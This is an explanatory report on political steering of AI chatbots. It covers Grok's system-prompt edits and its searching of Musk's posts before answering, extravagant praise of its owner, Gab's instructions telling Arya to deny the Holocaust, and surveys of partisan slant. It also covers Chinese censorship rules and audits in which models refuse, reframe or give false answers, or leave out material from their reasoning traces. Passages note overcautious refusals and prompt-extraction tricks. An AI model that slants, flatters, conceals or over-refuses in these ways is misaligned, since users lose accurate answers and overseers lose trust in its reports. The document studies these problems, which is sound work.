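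A live exchange that week followed the same pattern. On 10 July a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "societal polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation", Latin Times reported. Musk apologised for "this idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. By the next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's regular themes, according to WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station that interviewed the New York Times reporter Kate Conger.

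None of the lines quoted from the July prompts mentions fertility, but The Daily Beast reports that Grok had based its first answer partly on the World Economic Forum and government assessments. An instruction to distrust secondary sources could have weakened that support without replacing it, as the added sentence does in the empty-homes example. Grok 4 was also looking up Musk's posts that week, which could have supplied the new answer. With only one exchange on each side of the edit, chance could also have played a part.

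The Times also put the same questions to what The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This version serves as the experiment's control because it has no instructions on how to treat the media or political correctness.

### What the test isolates and what it leaves open

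The test is strong evidence because the reporters changed one thing at a time. In the formula for a language model's next token, the weights $\theta$ and the question stay the same, and only the part of $x$ that holds the system prompt differs. Repeating the questions helps to separate an edit's effect from ordinary variation between answers. Comparing live answers from May and July would not have isolated the effect of the prompt, because xAI had also changed the model in between and new search results would have come in.

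Because it holds the model fixed, the test is limited evidence about the Grok that people used. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, and the test leaves out any effect of that change. Replayed and live answers can also differ greatly. On the question about violence, the replayed Grok declined to answer with the May prompt, but the live Grok had readily blamed the right in June. This may be because live Grok can search the web and X, or because its prompt changed between May and June. The replay also misses any effect on political answers from instructions that nobody outside xAI has seen, such as those of 7 July.

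Survey questions with fixed answer choices, like yes-or-no tests, also miss changes of emphasis. The prompt may affect whether Grok follows the survey's format, since one of xAI's July revisions allowed it to disregard a forced format on political questions. Two versions could then give different survey answers because one of them disregarded the format.

The "more than half" figure also depends on which questions were asked. With more questions on abortion and fewer on taxes, the same prompts would have produced a smaller shift to the right. The count gives a slight change of wording on one question the same weight as a complete reversal on another. Economic and social answers went in different directions, which is more informative because a single left-right score would have hidden it.

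That split suggests xAI had limited control over the outcome. An instruction to think independently and distrust authority doesn't specify a political direction. It may favour smaller government on taxes and individual choice on abortion. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that a chatbot is "not that easy to control" and that Grok criticised Musk every day. Mowshowitz quotes a related argument from the OpenAI employee who posts as roon. Roon wrote that prompts can push a model towards a political position, but that its worldview and taboos come from training, so the result is likely to be full of contradictions. In his view, shifting a model's politics properly takes thousands of carefully written examples in post-training.

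### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

Within two days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a controversial question. They could see this because the app displayed each search query and a summary of the reasoning trace. Willison's *Grok: searching X* (2025) describes how he reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt by asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanding a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, produced the comment that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

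When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison of arguments from both sides. Grok also searched for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when someone asked about the best type of mango. It did not cite Musk in most tests by the news agency AFP, whose report SpaceDaily carried, but it did consult his posts about the New York mayoral election and said that a candidate's plans "could conflict with Elon's vision".

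eWeek reported that a July update had told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts, but when Willison got Grok to output its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, neither mentioned Musk. Models can invent such text, although this prompt contained lines that xAI had published elsewhere. Willison guessed that the behaviour was unintended. The prompt told the model that it was Grok 4, built by xAI, and a great deal of public text connects xAI with Musk. When a user asked what "you" think, the model had no opinion of its own to give, so it searched for statements by whoever seemed most closely connected with it.

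xAI soon gave much the same explanation. On 13 July a comment in Grok's prompt acknowledged that relying on its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and said that a fix to the model was on the way. Two days later, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports, the company stated that Grok had been searching for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". It added a line to the prompt saying that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

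Several people reproduced the searches, and xAI admitted them. Their cause is less certain because only xAI can examine the training. Grok told AFP that it had no instructions to consult Musk, but its denial is weak evidence. By the definition used here, this was not political steering unless someone intended it. It still let Musk's opinions influence political answers in a way that no one could have discovered by reading the system prompt. Press coverage could influence answers in the same way. xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral joke about the earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler".

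### From praise of Musk to "non-woke" Grok

In November 2025 Grok began to praise its owner, Elon Musk, extravagantly. It rated him smarter than Einstein and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Users turned this into a game and, according to Gizmodo, got Grok to say that he would also make a better film star than Tom Cruise and a better communist than Stalin. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, meaning questions worded to provoke bad answers. That is a fair explanation for some of the comparisons, but it does not explain why Grok answered "Elon Musk" when a user simply asked for the greatest person in modern history.

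Gizmodo's *Grok Would Still Choose Killing All Jews Over Destroying Elon Musk’s Brain* (2025) describes a later, worse reply, since deleted, in which Grok made the choice in the headline. The user had forced a choice between two terrible options, but most people would readily choose the other one. Nobody has produced an instruction that would explain either episode. The tendency that led Grok 4 to consult Musk's posts in July may have survived the prompt fix in another form, or xAI may have trained the model in a way that favoured him. It is impossible to tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

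The published prompts have become less useful for settling such questions. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the GitHub project where xAI posts them, listed the last change as six months old. It seems more likely that xAI had stopped updating the public copy than that it had left its prompts unchanged, because it released new versions of Grok during that time. Repeating the Times's test on those versions would require prompts from another source.

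Miller reported for Fox News that by 2026 Musk and xAI were promoting the newest version, Grok 4.20, as the only "non-woke" platform and citing its answers as proof. OpenAI replied that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses in its tests and real traffic showed any detectable political bias. Both companies were judging their own products. If OpenAI's figure counts all traffic, it is a poor measure of bias in political answers, since most requests to a chatbot are for things like recipes or computer code. xAI's comparison is also weak, because a seller who picks the questions can make almost any chatbot look evasive.

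### Is xAI correcting a slant that was already there?

xAI's defence is that other chatbots lean left and that Grok's instructions pull it back towards the truth. The premise has good support in the studies of inherited slant. According to eWeek, researchers attribute the left lean to training text that reflects a global perspective and to post-training that rewards "kind and fair" responses. Roon, who works for a competitor, said that it is hard to get a model even to the centre after this kind of training. The wording of the July prompts is also consistent with an honest attempt at balance, since they asked for sources from all parties and for evidence behind provocative claims.

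The result for unprompted Grok does not refute this defence. Without the prompt, Grok was fairly neutral in the sense that it answered like ChatGPT and Gemini, which xAI accuses of leaning left. The comparison shows that the prompt moved Grok away from its competitors. Whether the prompt introduced a slant or corrected one depends on where one puts the centre, which the test does not establish.

xAI's choice of corrections is harder to defend. A company that wanted to remove a general lean would measure it over many questions, adjust the model and measure again. xAI instead made its June and July changes after Musk complained publicly about single answers, and several studies supported one of those answers. A third of the answers in the Times's test then moved further left, so even by xAI's own standard the edits did not correct the lean evenly. The question about political violence was at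 least partly factual, but Grok went from calling for neutral statistics to blaming the same side as Musk.

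## Is an instruction to be neutral also political steering?

xAI defends its edits to Grok's prompt as a correction towards the centre. Other developers have also told their chatbots how to treat political subjects, sometimes to push a view and sometimes to keep views out. Under the definition used here, an instruction to be neutral is political steering only if the developer means it to favour or suppress a political view. That is hard to judge from the wording, because a rule that asks for balance can still help one side.

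### What Google, Gab, OpenAI and Anthropic told their models

In February 2024 Google let Gemini generate images of people, and within three weeks users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) mentions racially diverse people in response to requests for Nazi-era German soldiers, and non-white figures among the Founding Fathers of the United States. Google paused the generation of all images of people and published an explanation a day later. Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended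 and refused harmless requests.

Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, promised extensive testing before the feature came back. He did not say whether "tuning" meant training or extra words that Google's software added to users' requests. Users would have had trouble telling the two apart, because either way the picture did not match part of what they had typed.

Gemini's written answers had a related fault that month. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, recalls in *AI's Political Architecture* that a user asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm. Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person had to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. In both cases, Google had a reasonable aim (variety in pictures, restraint in opinions) but did not make the necessary exceptions.

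Gab, a far-right social network, told its default chatbot, Arya, what to believe. Gilbert reported in early 2024, in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, on the text Arya produced when prompted to reveal its instructions. The text included "You believe climate change is a scam" and "You believe the 2020 election was rigged", and it called the Holocaust narrative "exaggerated". A thread on the discussion site Lemmy, under the user name HeartyBeast, has a longer version with almost the same lines. Chatbots can invent such text, but they rarely invent it twice in the same words, so the lines are probably real unless one copy came from the other. The longer version also includes an instruction to "present multiple viewpoints on any topic", a few sentences before the list of Arya's beliefs.

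OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules that call for balance. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) quotes the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits" from the politics section of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude and a test of even-handedness in which the model argues opposing positions in response to paired prompts. Developers also use rules like these in post-training, so the rules can affect answers even when the system prompt doesn't mention politics.

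### What a neutrality instruction changes

Hall tested such an instruction with Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked a sample of Americans to compare the answers for slant, without showing them the models' names. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's.

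The researchers then instructed models to be neutral. People perceived significantly less left-leaning slant, with the largest drop among Republicans, and rated the neutral answers as better. In Harrison's example, about the death penalty, the answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, without the instruction, favored abolition and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. The answer from a Google model with the instruction included strong arguments from both sides and noted that American states remain divided.

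This is good evidence that a short instruction can change how people perceive political answers, but weaker evidence that it made the answers fairer. The neutral answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often, and some raters may have responded to the careful tone. Hall himself says that what people see as neutral may not be correct, and that neutral answers can reinforce the status quo. Still, in a later run in summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers above those that leaned their own way.

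The Washington Post put questions from the same study to six newer models in June 2026. Schaul (2026) explains in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that the models had to answer through the API in no more than 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The left-only share was 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Arya, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 for Grok 4.3, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

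Arya's result is odd for a product that Gab says it built on "conservative principles". Gab may have dropped the 2024 instructions, or the instructions may not have applied through the API. They may also have covered only some subjects, leaving the model's inherited slant on the rest.

OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings. An article on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, suggests a possible reason. Its author got similar results with the Post's system prompt, then removed parts of the test one after another.

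| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post's prompt contained nothing about politics. It set a length and a reading level and ruled out the first person, a title and any mention of the prompt. An answer limited to 30 words has little room for a second side. The author also suspected that the sentence "Do not give the essay a title" encouraged one-sided answers, since an essay usually argues for something, but that effect was within the margin of error. AI models scored these answers, but one of them agreed with the Post's own labels on 178 of 180.

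The last row depends on a judgement about which questions are contested. The author kept only those on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excluded a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The exclusion seems sensible, but a developer who instructs a chatbot to be balanced has to make the same kind of judgement, which determines which views the chatbot presents. In the Post's test, only Gemini offered an argument for conquest.

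Counting sides is also a weak test, because an answer can mention both sides and still recommend one. When the author had models rescore the answers for preference, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers still leaned left to some degree, compared with 29.5 per cent of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers leaned only moderately.

### Who gets an answer

A chatbot can also avoid taking sides by declining to give a view. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes that five other chatbots completed more readily. Most tests leave such refusals out or score them as centrist. Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, instead measured them and asked whether they depend on who the user is.

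The experiment consisted of 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most of them, the user first revealed a view over seven messages of small talk. On abortion, for example, the user held one of five randomly assigned positions, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The rest of the script stayed the same, so any differences between the groups of answers beyond chance come from what the user had revealed. Two AI models scored the position in each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

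| System | Answers on abortion that took no position | Average position when it took one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | From 4.8 for strong conservatives to 8.4 for strong liberals |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | From 0.1 to 8.2, depending on the user |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | From 6.7 to 8.4, depending on the user |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | From 0.1 to 4.1, depending on the user |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate |
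| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

Gemma refused everyone, while Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Those positions were moderate on average, so Claude did not simply agree with conservatives. Both models would still look centrist in a test that scores refusals at the midpoint, and no user could have noticed Claude's uneven treatment from a single conversation.

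Timoneda also had users talk about pineapple on pizza. All six systems moved towards the user's taste, which shows that they can adapt to a user and that something prevents them from doing so on abortion. On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and believers nearly the same answer. Gemma took no position in about half of its answers to sceptics. Grok's answers scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed nothing, and 6.8 with strong sceptics. Every system condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it.

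Scoring refusals at the midpoint can also hide a change between versions. Scored this way, Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July had similar averages on abortion, 5.1 and 4.7. But when Grok 3 took a position with strong liberals, it averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 never averaged above 4.7 with them. Timoneda had not registered this comparison in advance, and only one AI judge scored the answers.

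Timoneda calls all these patterns policies, whether a developer wrote them down or they emerged in training. The term is fair for regular behaviour, but it does not show that anyone at Anthropic decided to answer conservatives more often. The experiment ran the models through APIs or on local machines, so it provides little evidence about prompts in the consumer apps. Timoneda counted an answer that sets out both sides without endorsing either as a refusal, while the Post scored the same kind of answer as balanced. A developer therefore cannot satisfy both tests at once, and choosing between them means deciding what counts as neutral.

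### Is secrecy the only wrong?

On one view, every system prompt is an editorial choice. Someone has to decide how long answers are, which sources count and which questions have two sides, and these decisions all affect political answers. Many scholars add that a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told the Post that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about", and she asked companies to state the values they build in. If no prompt is neutral, the argument goes, companies can be blamed for hiding their political position but not for taking one.

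The LessWrong results support the premise, since instructions about format alone changed GPT-5.5's answers substantially. But it doesn't follow so easily that secrecy is the only thing to object to. If Gab had printed Arya's instructions above every answer, users would have been better informed, but Arya would still have been told to cast doubt on the Holocaust. A defender could reply that this is wrong because it is false, which is a separate complaint from steering, but they would then be conceding that secrecy is not the only problem. The reaction to Google's images also supports this, because people objected to what they could plainly see.

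The opposing view is that an instruction to reach a conclusion differs in kind from an instruction to give balance. "You believe the 2020 election was rigged" settles the answer before anyone presents evidence, while "Don't have an agenda" leaves it open. This difference is real, and it explains why the first instruction would trouble most people and the second would not. It is less useful for sorting whole prompts, because a prompt can contain both kinds of instruction. Arya's did, and Grok's July 2025 prompt called for sources from all parties but also instructed it to presume that the media were biased. A demand for balance can also favor one conclusion. A developer who required a chatbot to present two sides on whether the climate is warming would help the side with less evidence without naming it.

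The second view is closer to right, provided it considers an instruction's effects as well as its wording. An honest balance rule is an editorial choice with political effects, and it becomes steering when the developer adopts or keeps it because it helps a particular side.

### Telling balance from steering

Symmetry is the easiest thing to check, by swapping the parties in the instruction and seeing whether its author could still accept it. Arya's lines clearly fail this test. OpenAI's headings pass, but so does the sentence that tilted the empty-homes answer, because it names no party. The test therefore also has to swap the questions, as Anthropic's paired prompts do, and the users, as Timoneda's experiment does. In that experiment, GPT-5.5's answers on abortion were, on average, well to the liberal side for strong liberals but close to the midpoint for strong conservatives, despite OpenAI's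 stated aim. It is fair to treat two value judgements alike, but not a well-supported claim and a baseless one, and a chatbot that condemns Nazism to everyone does not need to balance that condemnation.

Developers vary in how much they disclose. Andrew Torba, Gab's chief executive, advertised Arya as a model in the "right-wing quadrant", but Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, found no public information on how Gab had trained or moderated it. A user could know Arya's political leaning and still not expect a specific claim about an election. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose far more. However, Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's post on even-handedness explains how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Both companies also use their own models to grade bias, and Hall objects that such grades often differ from what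 Americans perceive. His objection holds even though he is a paid adviser to Meta, a competitor, on what he describes as unrelated matters.

Another useful question is who gains from an instruction. The Grok instruction of February 2025 protected Musk and Trump from criticism, and no user had asked for that. Developers also gain from balance rules, which keep a company from being quoted as partisan, suit customers who prefer unslanted answers, and offer some protection now that the US government demands neutrality through an order on "woke AI". These gains don't by themselves make the rules suspect, since users benefit too. Who gains matters most when an instruction favours the developer or its allies and users would reject it if they saw it.

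The February instruction fails all of these standards, while Arya's fails on symmetry and only partly passes on disclosure. Google's image rule is harder to judge. The company chose to show a range of people, which some users regard as political, but nothing suggests that it wanted to rewrite the history of the Founding Fathers. On the available evidence, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules are not steering, but their models treat users unequally, which is a reason to test whether the rules work.

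## How does Chinese law shape what chatbots say about politics?

China requires every company that offers a chatbot to the public to keep certain political content out of its answers, whereas no law required anyone to edit Grok's prompt. The requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven central government ministries and agencies issued jointly and which took effect on 15 August 2023.

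Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values, from prosperity to friendship, that is too vague to guide a programmer. The prohibitions that follow are more definite, covering content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The article also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, restrictions most governments would recognise. The clause about the nation's image goes much further, because an accurate account of a massacre can harm that image.

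The authorities present these rules as safety policy. Article 1 lists their purposes as the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens. Article 3 places equal emphasis on development and security. A defender of the rules could add that American chatbots also refuse many requests. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, distinguishes "global censorship", which covers refusals shared by models from everywhere, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb, from "local censorship", which covers refusals that other developers' models do not share. Refusing questions about the history of Taiwan is local censorship, and public safety is a weak reason for it.

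The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China through an app or an API, and exempt research and internal use. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, interpret these steps as a condition for releasing a service. They report that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. The total had reached 611 by November 2025, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. If a provider finds illegal content in its chatbot's answers, Article 14 requires it to stop generating the content, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report the matter.

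### What a company must do to pass

A technical standard sets out the practical requirements for companies. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 with nearly the same numerical requirements. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the 2025 version.

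Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the 2025 version is formally a "recommended" standard. But a company that wants permission to operate has good reason to follow it, because its introduction lists filing among its uses, and TC260 told companies to submit a report on its tests when they filed.

Both versions list 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and closely follow the prohibitions in Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest concern matters such as copyright, privacy and reliability.

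A company that wants to launch a chatbot must first sample every source of training text and reject any in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which here mostly means content that carries one of the listed risks. It must then filter everything and check what is left. TC260 also barred companies from training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. The 2025 version omits this ban but keeps the filtering requirement.

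The company also has to write a keyword list and several banks of test questions. The minimum sizes and pass marks are as follows.

| Item | Minimum size | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | – | 4,000 items | 96% free of prohibited content |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% free of prohibited content |
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries, updated weekly | – | – |
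| Questions that test for all 31 risks | 2,000, updated monthly | 1,000 questions | 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500, updated monthly | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500, updated monthly | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

With the smallest permitted samples, up to 100 of the 1,000 answers may contain something prohibited. The model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions in the refusal bank and no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer.

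The test of answers applies to the model's output before any other program has processed it, so a company can't pass by adding a filter to an unrestricted model. The model itself has to give acceptable answers, which in practice requires post-training, a system prompt or both. The company also needs a filter, because Article 4 doesn't permit the one bad answer in ten that the test allows.

The standard requires a bank of questions that the model must answer, covering China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refuses everything about Chinese politics would therefore fail. To pass, a chatbot has to answer many such questions without harming the nation's image, and the safest way to do that is to repeat the official account. This isn't written in the standard, but it follows from the combined requirements.

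The company writes the keywords and questions itself, and neither version of the standard names a banned person or event. The minimum numbers for individual risks add up to 2,500 keywords, so the company decides how to fill at least three quarters of a 10,000-entry list. Under the 2024 rules, it could also run the assessment itself, with the signatures of its legal representative and the managers responsible for it.

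The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, then checks the results. According to a Carnegie Endowment report cited by Pan and Xu, specialised CAC teams audited models for "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. After a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the technology company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. The CAC can fine a company or shut down its service.

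A company that faces such penalties but doesn't know exactly what is prohibited has good reason to block too much. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong was the cause, though this is a guess about a single case. The limit on unnecessary refusals discourages excessive blocking, but only for questions like those the company chose for its own test.

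### Where the suppression happens

A company can meet these requirements at several points in the deployed system. The methods look different to users, and only some remain when someone downloads the model.

| Layer | What a user sees | If someone runs the weights at home |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Gaps in knowledge, or invented facts | Remains |
| Post-training | A stock refusal or an official statement | Remains |
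| System prompt | Often the same as post-training | Disappears, because the new host writes the prompt |
| Input or output filter | An error, or an answer that breaks off or vanishes | Disappears, unless the host adds one |

The output filter is the easiest to recognise. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's official app checks both questions and answers on its servers and interrupts or overwrites politically sensitive replies. The app shows the answer while the model is still writing it, so a user may read several sentences before they disappear. In manual tests, Pan and Xu also saw services end and delete whole conversations. The 2024 version of the standard went further and required companies to act against users who entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day, for instance by suspending their service. Under the 2025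 version, each company sets the limit and announces it to users.

Very little is known about the system prompts of Chinese chatbots. DeepSeek, for example, does not publish the prompt of its own service. TC260 required companies to check what users type "so as to guide the model to generate positive" content. A hidden instruction would be one way to do this, but the requirement doesn't specify a method.

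When a researcher runs an open-weight model on their own computer, without the company's prompt or filters, any suppression that remains must come from training. Naseh and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They gave it 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, and it clearly refused only 13. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website, although the researchers do not give a figure. Most of the refusals on the website therefore came from something Alibaba had added outside the model. The researchers could not tell what it was, and called the web layer "entirely black-box".

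Filters can remain even when a model runs on the user's own device. The 2025 standard also covers models that a company builds into a phone or other device. These models must check their own output against a keyword list, which the company updates whenever the device is online.

### Refusals, short answers and false statements

Pan and Xu compared how Chinese and American models answer questions about Chinese politics. They wrote 145 questions about events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They put the full set to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations per model for each language they tested.

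When the researchers asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none. The Chinese models also generally gave shorter answers, with Baichuan's averaging 172 characters. Refusals are short, which would explain some of the difference, but the Chinese models' answers were still shorter on average even with refusals excluded.

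Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning that they left out the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she was a journalist whom the authorities arrested. The rate was about 22 per cent for DeepSeek and between 6 and 10 per cent for the American models. But Baichuan and ChatGLM were at about 8 per cent, so Chinese and American models differed much less consistently on this measure than on refusals.

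Some of these answers disputed the question. One model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng, a well-known dissident, as a democracy activist. Others avoided the subject. One model answered a question about internet censorship by praising the government's efforts to create a "clean space" online. A few answers were invented, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. The people most likely to ask about Liu are those who don't know who he was, so they may not recognize the error.

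The study has limits. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and most of the models date from that year. The researchers tested the models through APIs, so they missed whatever the consumer apps add.

### What is in R1's weights

Naseh and colleagues studied one model, R1, in more detail. They collected questions about sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They then removed questions that any of three American models treated as harmful and kept only those that R1 censored. This filtering matters because OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 per cent of an older collection of sensitive questions, often because they really were harmful. A test using that collection would have overstated how many refusals were peculiar to China.

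R1 censored its answers to the remaining 10,030 questions. It normally writes a reasoning trace before it answers, but on these questions it left the trace empty. It replied to 97.3 per cent of them with a ready-made statement favourable to China and openly refused to answer the other 2.7 per cent. For instance, when asked about the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 began by saying that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and did not mention the movement's history.

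The preference for statements over refusals is expected under a standard that penalises both prohibited content and unnecessary refusals. It is harder to reconcile with Pan and Xu's finding that DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of their questions. The two teams used different questions and definitions. Pan and Xu also queried DeepSeek through an API, where a filter could have added refusals.

The researchers chose the 10,030 questions for being censored, so those questions cannot show how often R1 censors. To measure that, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 subjects and more than 90 per cent on 86. Even on the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to the famine of 1959 to 1961, it censored two thirds. However, R1 showed no sign of censorship when asked to summarise or translate articles that the authorities had deleted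 from the Chinese internet. Its training seems to have taught it to censor answers to direct questions rather than every mention of a subject.

DeepSeek-V3, the general model from which DeepSeek developed R1, censored 13.4 per cent of the same 10,030 questions. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output censored 0.3 per cent or less.

An experiment in the same study shows that a developer can add such behaviour in post-training with few censored examples. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. Censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects that the 30 examples did not cover, so a developer may get more of it than intended.

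R1 does sometimes write out its reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), another audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but many cases in which the final answer left out or rephrased material from the reasoning trace. This happened most with questions that mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people, which fits earlier research showing that Chinese censorship falls most heavily on material that could provoke collective action. A user who opened the trace could spot the omission, much as Grok's users did in February 2025.

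### Newer models and other languages

More recent tests find large differences between Chinese models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with influence campaigns. To distinguish refusals to avoid harm from refusals to avoid criticising China, it compares responses to requests involving harmless political claims with responses to requests involving claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests involving harmless claims and 18 per cent of those involving critical ones, a drop of 78 points. Compliance dropped by 55 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3, but by less than 10 for ten of the nineteen models tested. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests involving claims critical of China, which suggests that its refusals came from general caution about politics.

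Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, also filters its API, and the filter returned an error for 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China. If the benchmark counts these errors as failures to comply, they account for at most about 28 of Kimi's 64 points. The rest must come from the model or from something else in Moonshot's service.

Open refusals may be becoming less common. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes this change in models that handle images as well as text. A test that only counts refusals would record the shift to reframing as an improvement.

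The language of the question also affects the answer. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, compared models' answers with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of them in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, also reported that DeepSeek's 2025 models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. A US agency has an interest in showing Chinese products to be worse, which makes the comparison with American models more open to suspicion than the difference between languages within a single model.

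Naseh and colleagues selected 10,030 questions that R1 censored in English, so the English rate was 100 per cent by design. When they translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6 per cent in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. Some of the drop in Korean and Farsi may come from the change in wording rather than the language, since rewording the questions in English might also have lowered the rate.

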